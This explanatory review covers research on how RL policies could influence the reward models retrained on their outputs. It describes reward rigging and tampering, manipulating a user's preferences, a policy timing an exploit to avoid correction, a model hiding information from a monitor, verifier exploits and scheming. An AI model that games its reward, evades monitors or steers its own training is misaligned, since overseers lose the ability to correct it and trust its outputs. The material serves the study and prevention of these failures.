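An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that the reward is for a white win is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

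Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for every unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one, usually with a larger set of possible environments, that leads to the same best behaviour. In the example with two independent parents, their construction uses strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function when both parents would say "banker". An uninfluenceable process therefore protects against manipulation but may still learn a reward function that nobody wants.

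Rigging can also make an agent choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every candidate reward function. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The agent gets 10 − 1 = 9 if it asks her and 1 if it asks the father, so it asks her in order to get the banker function, which gives higher rewards. But asking the father would have been better by 1 under either function.

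The best policy for an unriggable process never does this. For every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces such a loss, even if the original process does not.

The researchers also trained agents in a small grid with money, a stethoscope and the two parents. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct. They compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, which pursued the reward function it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

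| Parents' answers | Reward the ordinary agent expects | Its reward under the correct function | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking. Without an answer, its reward function remains an even mixture of the banker's and doctor's rewards, so it can collect half the banker's reward by going for the money. The equivalent in a reward refresh would be a policy that avoids the outputs on which raters would correct the reward model.

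### Tampering with feedback

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses agents that interfere with the process producing their rewards. One form of interference is feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the data or updates that train its reward function.

In one example, an agent on a grid should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent receives the correct function if it passes the user, but it can also step on two squares that change the rewards directly. An ordinary agent that maximises its total reward uses those squares to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both.

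One solution is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, even if that function later changes. A rock-collecting agent then gains nothing by changing that function to reward diamonds. But if it foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe a version that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the two squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

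An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function cannot prepare for a correction it could have predicted, and it will not protect a good reward function from accidental damage. It may still want to change its reward function if that function affects the world directly, for example because people cooperate only with agents that have certain goals.

### When people's preferences change

A refreshed reward model could measure people's preferences perfectly and still reward the AI for influencing them, if the AI has changed those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled this by letting a person's reward function change over time. They define an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would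 if the AI did nothing.

In one example, an AI can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. As with output B, the AI accepts a lower reward now for a higher reward later.

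Keeping Bob's original preferences would prevent this if the developers recorded them before he changed. If they recorded them afterwards, the AI would work to keep him a conspiracy theorist. Periodic retraining might not help, because Bob would keep saying he wanted more of the same.

A shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and can remove the incentive for slow influence, but it can also hide long-term harm. Clickbait, for example, attracts users now but reduces their trust later, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead may choose it while one that looks further ahead avoids it.

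Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious. The most cautious one permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except doing nothing.

### Why ordinary training gives no direct push

Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed during each update. It raises the probability of outputs that score well now and gives them no credit for changing later scores. Updating the reward model often does not change this. In the method of Asghari and colleagues, each round updates the reward model and then uses the new version to update the policy.

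Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what this leaves out. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters after retraining on the policy's outputs, and J the policy's expected score minus the penalty for moving away from its starting version. The full effect of a small change in the policy is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ).

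Ordinary training uses only ∂J/∂θ, the change in score under a fixed reward model. The remaining product is the steering term, which measures how the policy's outputs change the score by changing the reward model.

Leaving out the steering term removes the direct push toward influence, but it can also make exploits worse. If raters judge accurately, retraining lowers the score of an overpaid output, and a policy that took this into account would avoid the output. In a simplified version, the steering term for one output is

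−(current score − true value) · (sensitivity of the score to training)².

The steering term is negative when the reward model gives too much reward. In experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, adding it improved a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, an AI judge preferred the model trained with the term 440 times and the ordinary model 256 times, with 121 ties. This version had access to the judgements used as the true preferences. A version that estimated the reward model's errors from its recent changes won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

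These labels were correct by construction. If raters overrate an output, their judgement replaces its true value in the formula, and the steering term can change sign. For example, the reward model initially scores output B at 0.8, but training on the raters' labels raises that score to 1.5, so the steering term would favour B. Depending on the labels, looking ahead can either discourage exploits or reward the policy for influencing its reward model.

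The calculation also assumes that the same policy supplies the training data and then receives the new scores. A policy that could behave differently before and after a refresh might hold back an exploit. Suppose an exploit earns 1.2 and an honest output earns 1, and that raters would correct the exploit if they saw it. With one round before the last refresh and ten after it, a policy that used the exploit immediately would earn 1.2 once and then 1 per round, for a total of 11.2. A policy that saved it would earn 1 once and then 1.2 per round, for a total of 13. A spammer who waits until after a release to send the real advertisement benefits in the same way.

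### Episodes that span a refresh

A policy can have an incentive to shape its reward model if developers retrain that model during an episode, the sequence of actions whose rewards are added together to train the policy. When an episode is one answer to one prompt, the retraining happens between episodes. But an agent might work on one task for weeks while its developers retrain the reward model on its early work. If the agent's training then credits the early work with the later rewards, it optimises the sum in the two-round example.

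*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation without a refresh. A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests, so the model's earlier actions shaped the measure that scored its later ones. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests.

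### Selection among training runs

Even if each policy update ignores the future, developers may compare whole training runs and keep the best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this selection can expose an incentive that the training algorithm had hidden. They call an incentive hidden if influence would improve performance but the learner does not learn to use it.

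In their test, an agent plays a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that never does averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only the current reward, so the agents should not cooperate, and with a basic learning algorithm they almost never did.

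The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, because those that had acted to increase their later rewards scored better and were copied.

Selection was not always necessary. In three of five runs with Q-learning, another common algorithm, agents kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time without it. An agent that mostly repeats its last action can wrongly credit its current cooperation with the benefit of its previous cooperation. A policy also changes gradually between refreshes, so a similar error is conceivable.

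Developers could create the same kind of selection by running several pairs of policies and reward models and keeping the highest-scoring pair. In the two-round example, they would keep the run that produced B because it scores 2.3 instead of 2, and they would do the same if they compared only the final scores, 1.5 and 1. Scoring every policy with one separate reward model, or having experts judge samples from each, would remove this advantage unless that model or those experts made the same mistake as the raters.

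Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment would benefit another. In the simple tests, this usually brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection, although with a population of ten it sometimes stayed as high as 20%. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further. Swapping reward models between policies would be a similar measure, but the recommender result is a reason not to rely on it.

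### A model with aims beyond the episode

A model could also try to influence the refresh because it already has aims of its own. *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out three conditions for a related danger, in which a model seeks high reward during training to gain power later. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about what happens after the episode, and expect high reward to serve those longer-term aims. A model that met the first two conditions might also choose outputs for their effect on the next reward model, even if training did not reward this.

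Training would discourage such a choice whenever it lowered the immediate score. Output B loses 0.2 each time, so strict training would make it rarer. *Scheming AIs* uses "slack" to mean how much training allows behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. With enough slack, a model could keep producing B. It could also influence the refresh without losing reward by choosing between outputs that score equally well. The evidence for this route is mainly theoretical arguments and experiments that create some of the conditions artificially.

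### Learning a reward that the policy cannot influence

One remedy is to make the learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now, and that can write the goal itself. If the agent must instead pursue the goal that someone would have written had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its goal.

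The closest equivalent for a reward model would be to train it only on outputs from a fixed policy, so that the policy in training cannot affect it. But developers refresh the reward model so that raters see the new policy's exploits, which the fixed policy may never produce.

A less restrictive method, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants. The agent can then discount feedback that it has corrupted. This requires knowing how likely each response would be for every possible set of wishes. The agent cannot learn these probabilities from its own data, because it never observes the user's true wishes, so the designers must specify them. If the probabilities are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction or trust a manipulated one.

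A counterfactual agent avoids this problem by predicting what feedback people would have given if a fixed, safe policy had been in control. It needs a good causal model of how people respond, and the calculation can take a lot of compute. The agent may also ignore a useful correction if raters discovered an exploit only because the new policy used it, since they would not have made that correction under the safe policy.

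With both methods, the agent may still want to learn more about the user's wishes, and it might do so by harmful means such as forceful interrogation. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle much of it in advance, which is difficult if they expect to discover their mistakes during training.

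### Short horizons with approval from an overseer

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method that removes later rewards from the objective. It rewards each action with

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer's approval reflects how useful they expect the action to be later. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards under this objective. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

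In the two-round example, A starts with an advantage of 0.2. An overseer who realises that B would spoil the reward model gives B less approval, and A wins. B can win only if the overseer rates B's future usefulness more than 0.2 higher than A's.

In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward than the one trained the ordinary way, but its programs did better on the thorough tests. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor did not notice it, but with MONA it did not learn to do this, even though the rewards were the same.

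The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. Even without this mistake, one-step exploits can remain, such as flattering the user or writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

MONA may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The move baffled expert players at first but later proved brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose possible harms they considered limited.

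Replacing a perfect overseer with a trained model may reduce performance further. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to this exploit in 91.5% of cases. MONA with perfect approval never did, and it produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When a trained model gave the approval, Heath also saw no exploits, but the best agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

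Heath attributes the poor performance to insufficient training, since the new runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of exploits is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has hardly learned the task may not have learned to exploit it either.

Short horizons also do not prevent selection among training runs. The agents in Krueger and colleagues' game were already training only on the current reward when population-based training made them cooperate. Developers who use MONA would still need to compare runs by a measure that the policies could not influence.

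## Experiments with reward models retrained on policy output

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 retrained a reward model on a policy's outputs or adjusted the reward model's training data as the policy changed. The sources of their labels ranged from a simulated rater that was correct by definition to a rule that marked each new answer as better than the old one. These differences in label source probably explain much of the variation in the results.

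### Labels that are right by definition

The four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters and, in most tests, a reward model with 70 million. A third model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled every comparison. Its score, called the gold score, also defined true quality, so its labels were correct by definition. The experiment therefore excluded exploits like the hidden fallacy, which survive because raters miss them. Any exploit that survived did so because the small reward model had not learned enough from correct labels.

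In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats (a unit from information theory) from its starting version. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at that distance. The small reward model's scores also moved closer to the gold scores with each round. Most of this progress came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, remained after the fourth round in every setup.

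Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of scores from the two reward models, since averages hide part of the problem. The mismatch shrank as the policy's answers became more like those in the latest training data, then grew again once they moved beyond them. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. Retraining corrects the reward model on answers similar to the previous policy's, but the next policy can still find errors on answers that differ more.

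Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse than those that restarted. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although restarted policies with the same kind of training data improved every time. One reason is that long training makes a policy's answers more uniform, which leaves it fewer alternatives to learn from. Restarting, however, discards anything useful the policy learned in the previous round. As a compromise, the researchers averaged the parameters of the previous round's first and last policies and started from the result. Policies trained this way improved steadily, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

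Such a loop may never settle down. Wolf and colleagues compare it to classifiers whose decisions change the behaviour of the people they judge, as a spam filter changes what spammers send. In research on these classifiers, a model is stable if retraining it on the behaviour it causes leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in behaviour.

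Policy training generally breaks this condition. The experiment set the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting policy at 0.0001. At that strength, raising an answer's score by 0.001 would multiply its odds under the ideal policy by about 22,000. Real training stops far short of the ideal policy, but a slightly different reward model can still lead to quite different answers.

Correct labels also help little if the reward model is too simple to use them. In small-scale tests by Gauthier and colleagues, ordinary retraining was especially likely to fail when the reward model could not represent true quality. Such a model will misjudge some outputs no matter how many correct labels it is trained on, and the policy can keep moving towards those outputs.

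### Keeping, dropping or reweighting old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of handling comparisons from earlier rounds: keeping them all, using only the latest round, and drawing an equal sample from every round. By the fourth round, the first method gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons and the other two gave it 1,000 each. Keeping everything worked best, particularly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its starting version. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Since those two datasets were the same size, the advantage of keeping everything seems to come more from the quantity of data than from its variety.

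Old data can slow a spam filter's response to real changes in legitimate mail. The experiment did not have this problem because the simulated rater's preferences never changed, so old comparisons were as valid as new ones. The only drawback of keeping them was that the reward model took longer to train with every round. Developers who revise their instructions to raters would have to consider whether the old labels still apply.

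Combining the reward models from different rounds was at first less effective than combining their data. Averaging the models' scores or parameters was no better than using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores worked much better, as did always taking the lowest score from any round's model. Both worked almost as well as keeping all the data. Under the lowest-score rule, an exploit gets a high score only if every round's model gives it one.

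A developer can also adapt a reward model to a new policy without collecting any new answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the original comparisons and gave more weight to those that the current policy was more likely to produce. For a pair of answers A and B, the weight before smoothing is

[P_now(A) · P_now(B)] / [P_start(A) · P_start(B)].

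P_start and P_now are the probabilities that the original and current policies write a given answer. If the current policy is twice as likely as the original to write each of the two answers in a pair, the pair counts four times as much. The policy can influence how much each old judgement counts but can't add examples, so it has little opportunity to poison the reward model. The method also can't correct a new exploit that appears in none of the old comparisons, because it only reweights those comparisons.

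Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with a fixed reward model and with an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the policy's answers, using synthetic labels. They used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model to produce the original labels and evaluate the results. The table shows how often that model scored the policy's answer above a reference answer.

| Policy and task | Fixed reward model | Retrained on policy answers with synthetic labels | Old labels reweighted |
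|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

In three of the four cases, retraining on fresh answers with synthetic labels was worse than not retraining. This fits the idea that new data help only if their labels are good. However, the researchers had to write their own version of that method, and on summaries they trained it for only two thirds as long as the policy with the fixed reward model. Its result for Pythia summaries also varied widely across three runs, and the other rows come from single runs.

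The success of reweighting is hard to interpret as well. Raw weights can become extreme, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. If each answer in a pair is a thousand times as likely as before, the raw weight is a million, but the smoothed weight is only about 1.014. They also penalised the policy for moving away from its most recent version instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison on summaries, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The complete method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model.

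### Labels from a rule checker

In mathematics, a program can easily label answers independently by comparing the final answer with the known solution. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) used such a program to update a reward model at every step of policy training. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the reward model scored them using the reference solution. The program then selected an answer that matched the known solution. A second language model rewrote this answer to reach a wrong result, and the program confirmed that it no longer matched. Training the reward model on the pair widened the gap between their scores.

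Hong and colleagues chose the checker because the answers it accepts are usually correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. It also rejected 37% of the correct answers, often because it could not parse an unusual format. It therefore scores a policy rather harshly, but the answers it accepts are good positive examples.

The table shows the average accuracy of two small policies on five sets of mathematics problems.

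| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The published averages for the first and third Qwen rows do not match the five individual scores, so the table gives recalculated averages. The difference is large only for the fixed reward model, for which the paper reports an average of 38.91%.

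With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while its accuracy collapsed. With updates to the reward model, the reward stayed at around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The updates prevented the collapse, but the final policies were only half a percentage point better than those trained with the rule checker alone, so a developer who already has a good checker gains little from adding a reward model.

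The policy's choice of data did not harm the reward model, whose accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout. Only accepted answers entered the training data, and the other language model wrote the negative examples, so the policy's exploits never appeared as negative examples. The updates worked without them, which is a little surprising, possibly because each wrong answer was a rewritten correct answer. The two shared much of their style, so the reward model had to use the result to tell them apart.

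The 96% figure could be too high for difficult questions. On the benchmark, the checker accepted 63% of correct answers and 2.7% of wrong ones. If only one in ten of a policy's answers were correct and these rates stayed the same, 72% of the accepted answers would be correct. A policy that learned to write wrong answers the checker accepts could lower this further. The experiment showed no sign of such a decline.

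### When every policy update counts as an improvement

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, retrained a reward model without raters or reference answers. They first trained a policy on comparisons labelled by the current reward model. Then they had the policies from before and after the update answer the same prompts, and labelled the updated policy's answer as the better one. They trained the reward model on these pairs and on some comparisons labelled by the original reward model.

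The method improved both the policy and the reward model. After two updates, the score of the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rose from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers and scores are corrected for length. A similar policy trained three times against the fixed reward model reached 47.2%, even though it used more of the data. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, nearly all of it from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%.

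Shi and colleagues think the reward model learned most about reasoning because the policy was already good at it and supplied better examples. Accuracy in the other three categories fell after the first update, but had recovered in two of them by the end. The retrained reward model also worked better than the original for training a different policy, Mistral-7B, so it had not simply adapted to one policy's outputs.

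The labels are right only if the update improved the policy. Suppose an update instead spreads an exploit from 10% of answers to 60%, and the old and new answers to a prompt are otherwise equally good. Only the new answer contains the exploit in 54% of pairs, and only the old one does in 4%. The labels therefore favour the exploit in 54 of every 58 pairs where just one answer contains it. A reward model that fits these labels will score an answer with the exploit ln(54/4) = 2.6 points above one without it. The next policy is then rewarded even more for using the exploit.

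Two safeguards in the method would probably miss this. Before accepting an update, the researchers choose the version of the policy whose answers most often beat the previous policy's, and they stop if it wins less than 60% of the time. But the old reward model, which the exploit fools, scores these comparisons. The second safeguard, a filter, then removes pairs in which this reward model scores the older answer much higher. In the example, these could include many of the 4% that would have counted against the exploit.

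A malware detector trained on its own verdicts has much the same weakness. The good results on GPT-4's comparisons suggest that most of the updates in the experiment really improved the policy. But the experiment used only two policy updates per round, and Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited repetition could lead to over-optimisation. An outside judge could catch an update that made the policy worse by comparing a sample of old and new answers before the new ones become positive examples.

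### Retraining on exploits that developers already know

The counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues comes closest to what a developer would do after discovering an exploit. A language model read the policy's replies during training and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to overrate. These included asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options, and explaining the science behind an exercise unprompted. By the end of training, more than 90% of the policy's replies to new conversations contained at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply contained more than four.

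To retrain the reward model, the researchers paired replies that showed at least one habit with replies to the same prompt that showed none. The next policy relied mostly on new exploits, so the added data had probably corrected at least some of the old ones but had not made the reward model robust.

The choice of positive examples may have contributed to this. A preferred reply had to be free of the 20 habits and, to ensure quality, also score in the top quarter according to the old reward model. But if that model overrated a habit not on the list, replies with that habit were more likely to enter the data as good examples. Baldo and colleagues did not test whether this happened. Developers could check by having an independent judge choose the positive examples.

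The retrained model's test accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the new exploits. In *Cooper*, benchmark accuracy also hardly changed, but the updates kept the policy from exploiting the reward model.

Baldo and colleagues had more success making corrections during policy training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies and could add a penalty for a habit that the reward model appeared to favour. Another model checked every reply against the current list of penalised habits and subtracted 0.5 points for each match. This resembles a spam filter that adds hand-written rules to its learned score. The table shows peak and final quality on outside tests.

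| Task and scale | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, end | With penalties, best | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, 0 to 100 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties reduced the decline but did not stop it completely. They also improved results with the retrained reward model. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the outside tests, which could have favoured the method. For counselling, two other AI judges also rated the policy with penalties higher in the end. The penalties still depend on a model detecting a pattern in the replies, so an exploit that the model classifies as good counselling would remain.

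### Why the training record cannot reveal every error

An imperfect checker creates a difficulty that no amount of logging can solve. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied policies trained with a fixed verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. They assumed that it accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then

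share of correct answers = p · (1 − q).

Training raises p and pays no attention to q. If q rises fast enough, the policy gets more reward while giving fewer correct answers.

Moya and colleagues worked out when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change of the policy's parameters most increases the logarithm of the probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively. In an idealised version of training with very small steps, q grows exactly when

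(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The first term can be positive or negative, depending on whether learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows as errors become more common, because each accepted error receives as much reward as a correct answer.

For instance, if the first term is −0.2 and the squared distance is 1, the share of errors falls while q is below 20% and rises when q is above it. Results in the researchers' simulations similarly depended on the starting point. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness improved throughout. With 30% it improved and then declined, and with 50% it declined from the beginning. This is another reason to restart from the original policy after a refresh, since the latest policy may begin with a much larger share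 of errors.

Moya and colleagues also proved that these errors cannot always be detected from the training record. If a verifier accepts both A and B as answers to the same question, and only one is correct, the rewards, the policy's probabilities and every later update are the same whichever one it is. A change that makes errors rarer if A is correct would make correct answers rarer if B is correct. More data from the same verifier cannot show which answer is correct.

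This worst-case result means that no monitor can be right under every possible set of correct answers, though one with some mathematical knowledge may still make good guesses about A and B. The result also shows that a reward refresh needs information from outside the old label source.

Audits provide such information. Moya and colleagues propose a method in which someone checks whether a sample of the accepted answers is really correct, and training then makes the errors found less likely. Doing this directly could also make similar correct answers less likely, so the method removes the part of the correction that would change the total acceptance rate. Since the verifier accepts all correct answers, any fall in accepted errors caused by the correction must then come with an equal rise in correct answers.

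The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace a row of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. Copying the hint therefore earned full reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

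Auditing a quarter of the replies would still take over 25,000 expert judgements in a training run as long as Baldo's, which had more than 100,000 replies. The digit task also has a single obvious exploit, so a few audits reveal much about the remaining errors. The assumption that the verifier accepts all correct answers fails for the checker in *Cooper*, which rejected more than a third of them. With such a checker, fewer accepted errors would not necessarily mean more correct answers.

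The audits in this experiment corrected the policy's updates but did not change the verifier. Developers could also add audited answers to the reward model's retraining data, but Moya and colleagues did not test this.

### Models trained to write data that changes another model

All these policies were trained to score highly on their current answers. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, by Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), instead uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for how its writing affects another model. A version of Llama 3.2 paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and a second model was trained on the paraphrases. The researchers then calculated how much giving each paraphrase slightly more weight in training would have moved the second model towards a chosen goal, and used that number as the paraphrase's reward.

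The writer learned to control the second model precisely. In one experiment, GPT-2, an older language model, trained on the paraphrases in the ordinary way. Afterwards, the increases and decreases in a 21-by-21 block of its parameters formed a QR code. The first paraphrase in the dataset was an ordinary line about a man's life and career. In another experiment, the writer learned from the rewards alone to produce a particular identification code that its instructions never mentioned.

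To achieve this precision, Thrush and colleagues had to calculate the effect of each text through the second model's training, in some tests over 96 steps. For a smaller image, showing the number 67, only a writer trained with all 96 steps achieved a perfect result, and only on a second attempt with different articles. Cruder calculations that ignored how the second model's optimiser adjusts its steps did not work. A policy in an ordinary reward refresh receives only the scores of its answers and none of this information.

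Language models can also attempt something similar when asked. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that a model instructed to write harmful training data could eventually get it past a safety screen.

In both studies, the researchers made changing another model the goal. Thrush and colleagues' reward for each text is closely related to Gauthier and colleagues' steering term, which ordinary policy training leaves out. The QR code shows that a model can learn to use this kind of influence if its training rewards it, but not that a policy would discover it without such a reward.

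Of the experiments described here, the one by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether a policy steers the retraining of its own reward model. However, the researchers added the steering term to the policy's training themselves, and because their labels were accurate, the term discouraged exploits. A direct test would use raters with a known blind spot and train a policy across several rounds of reward model retraining, with credit for later rewards. It would also need a comparison policy trained in the same way, but whose answers were never used to retrain the reward model. If only the first policy learned to give up reward before a retraining round to earn more afterwards, that would be good evidence of steering. None of these experiments made that comparison.
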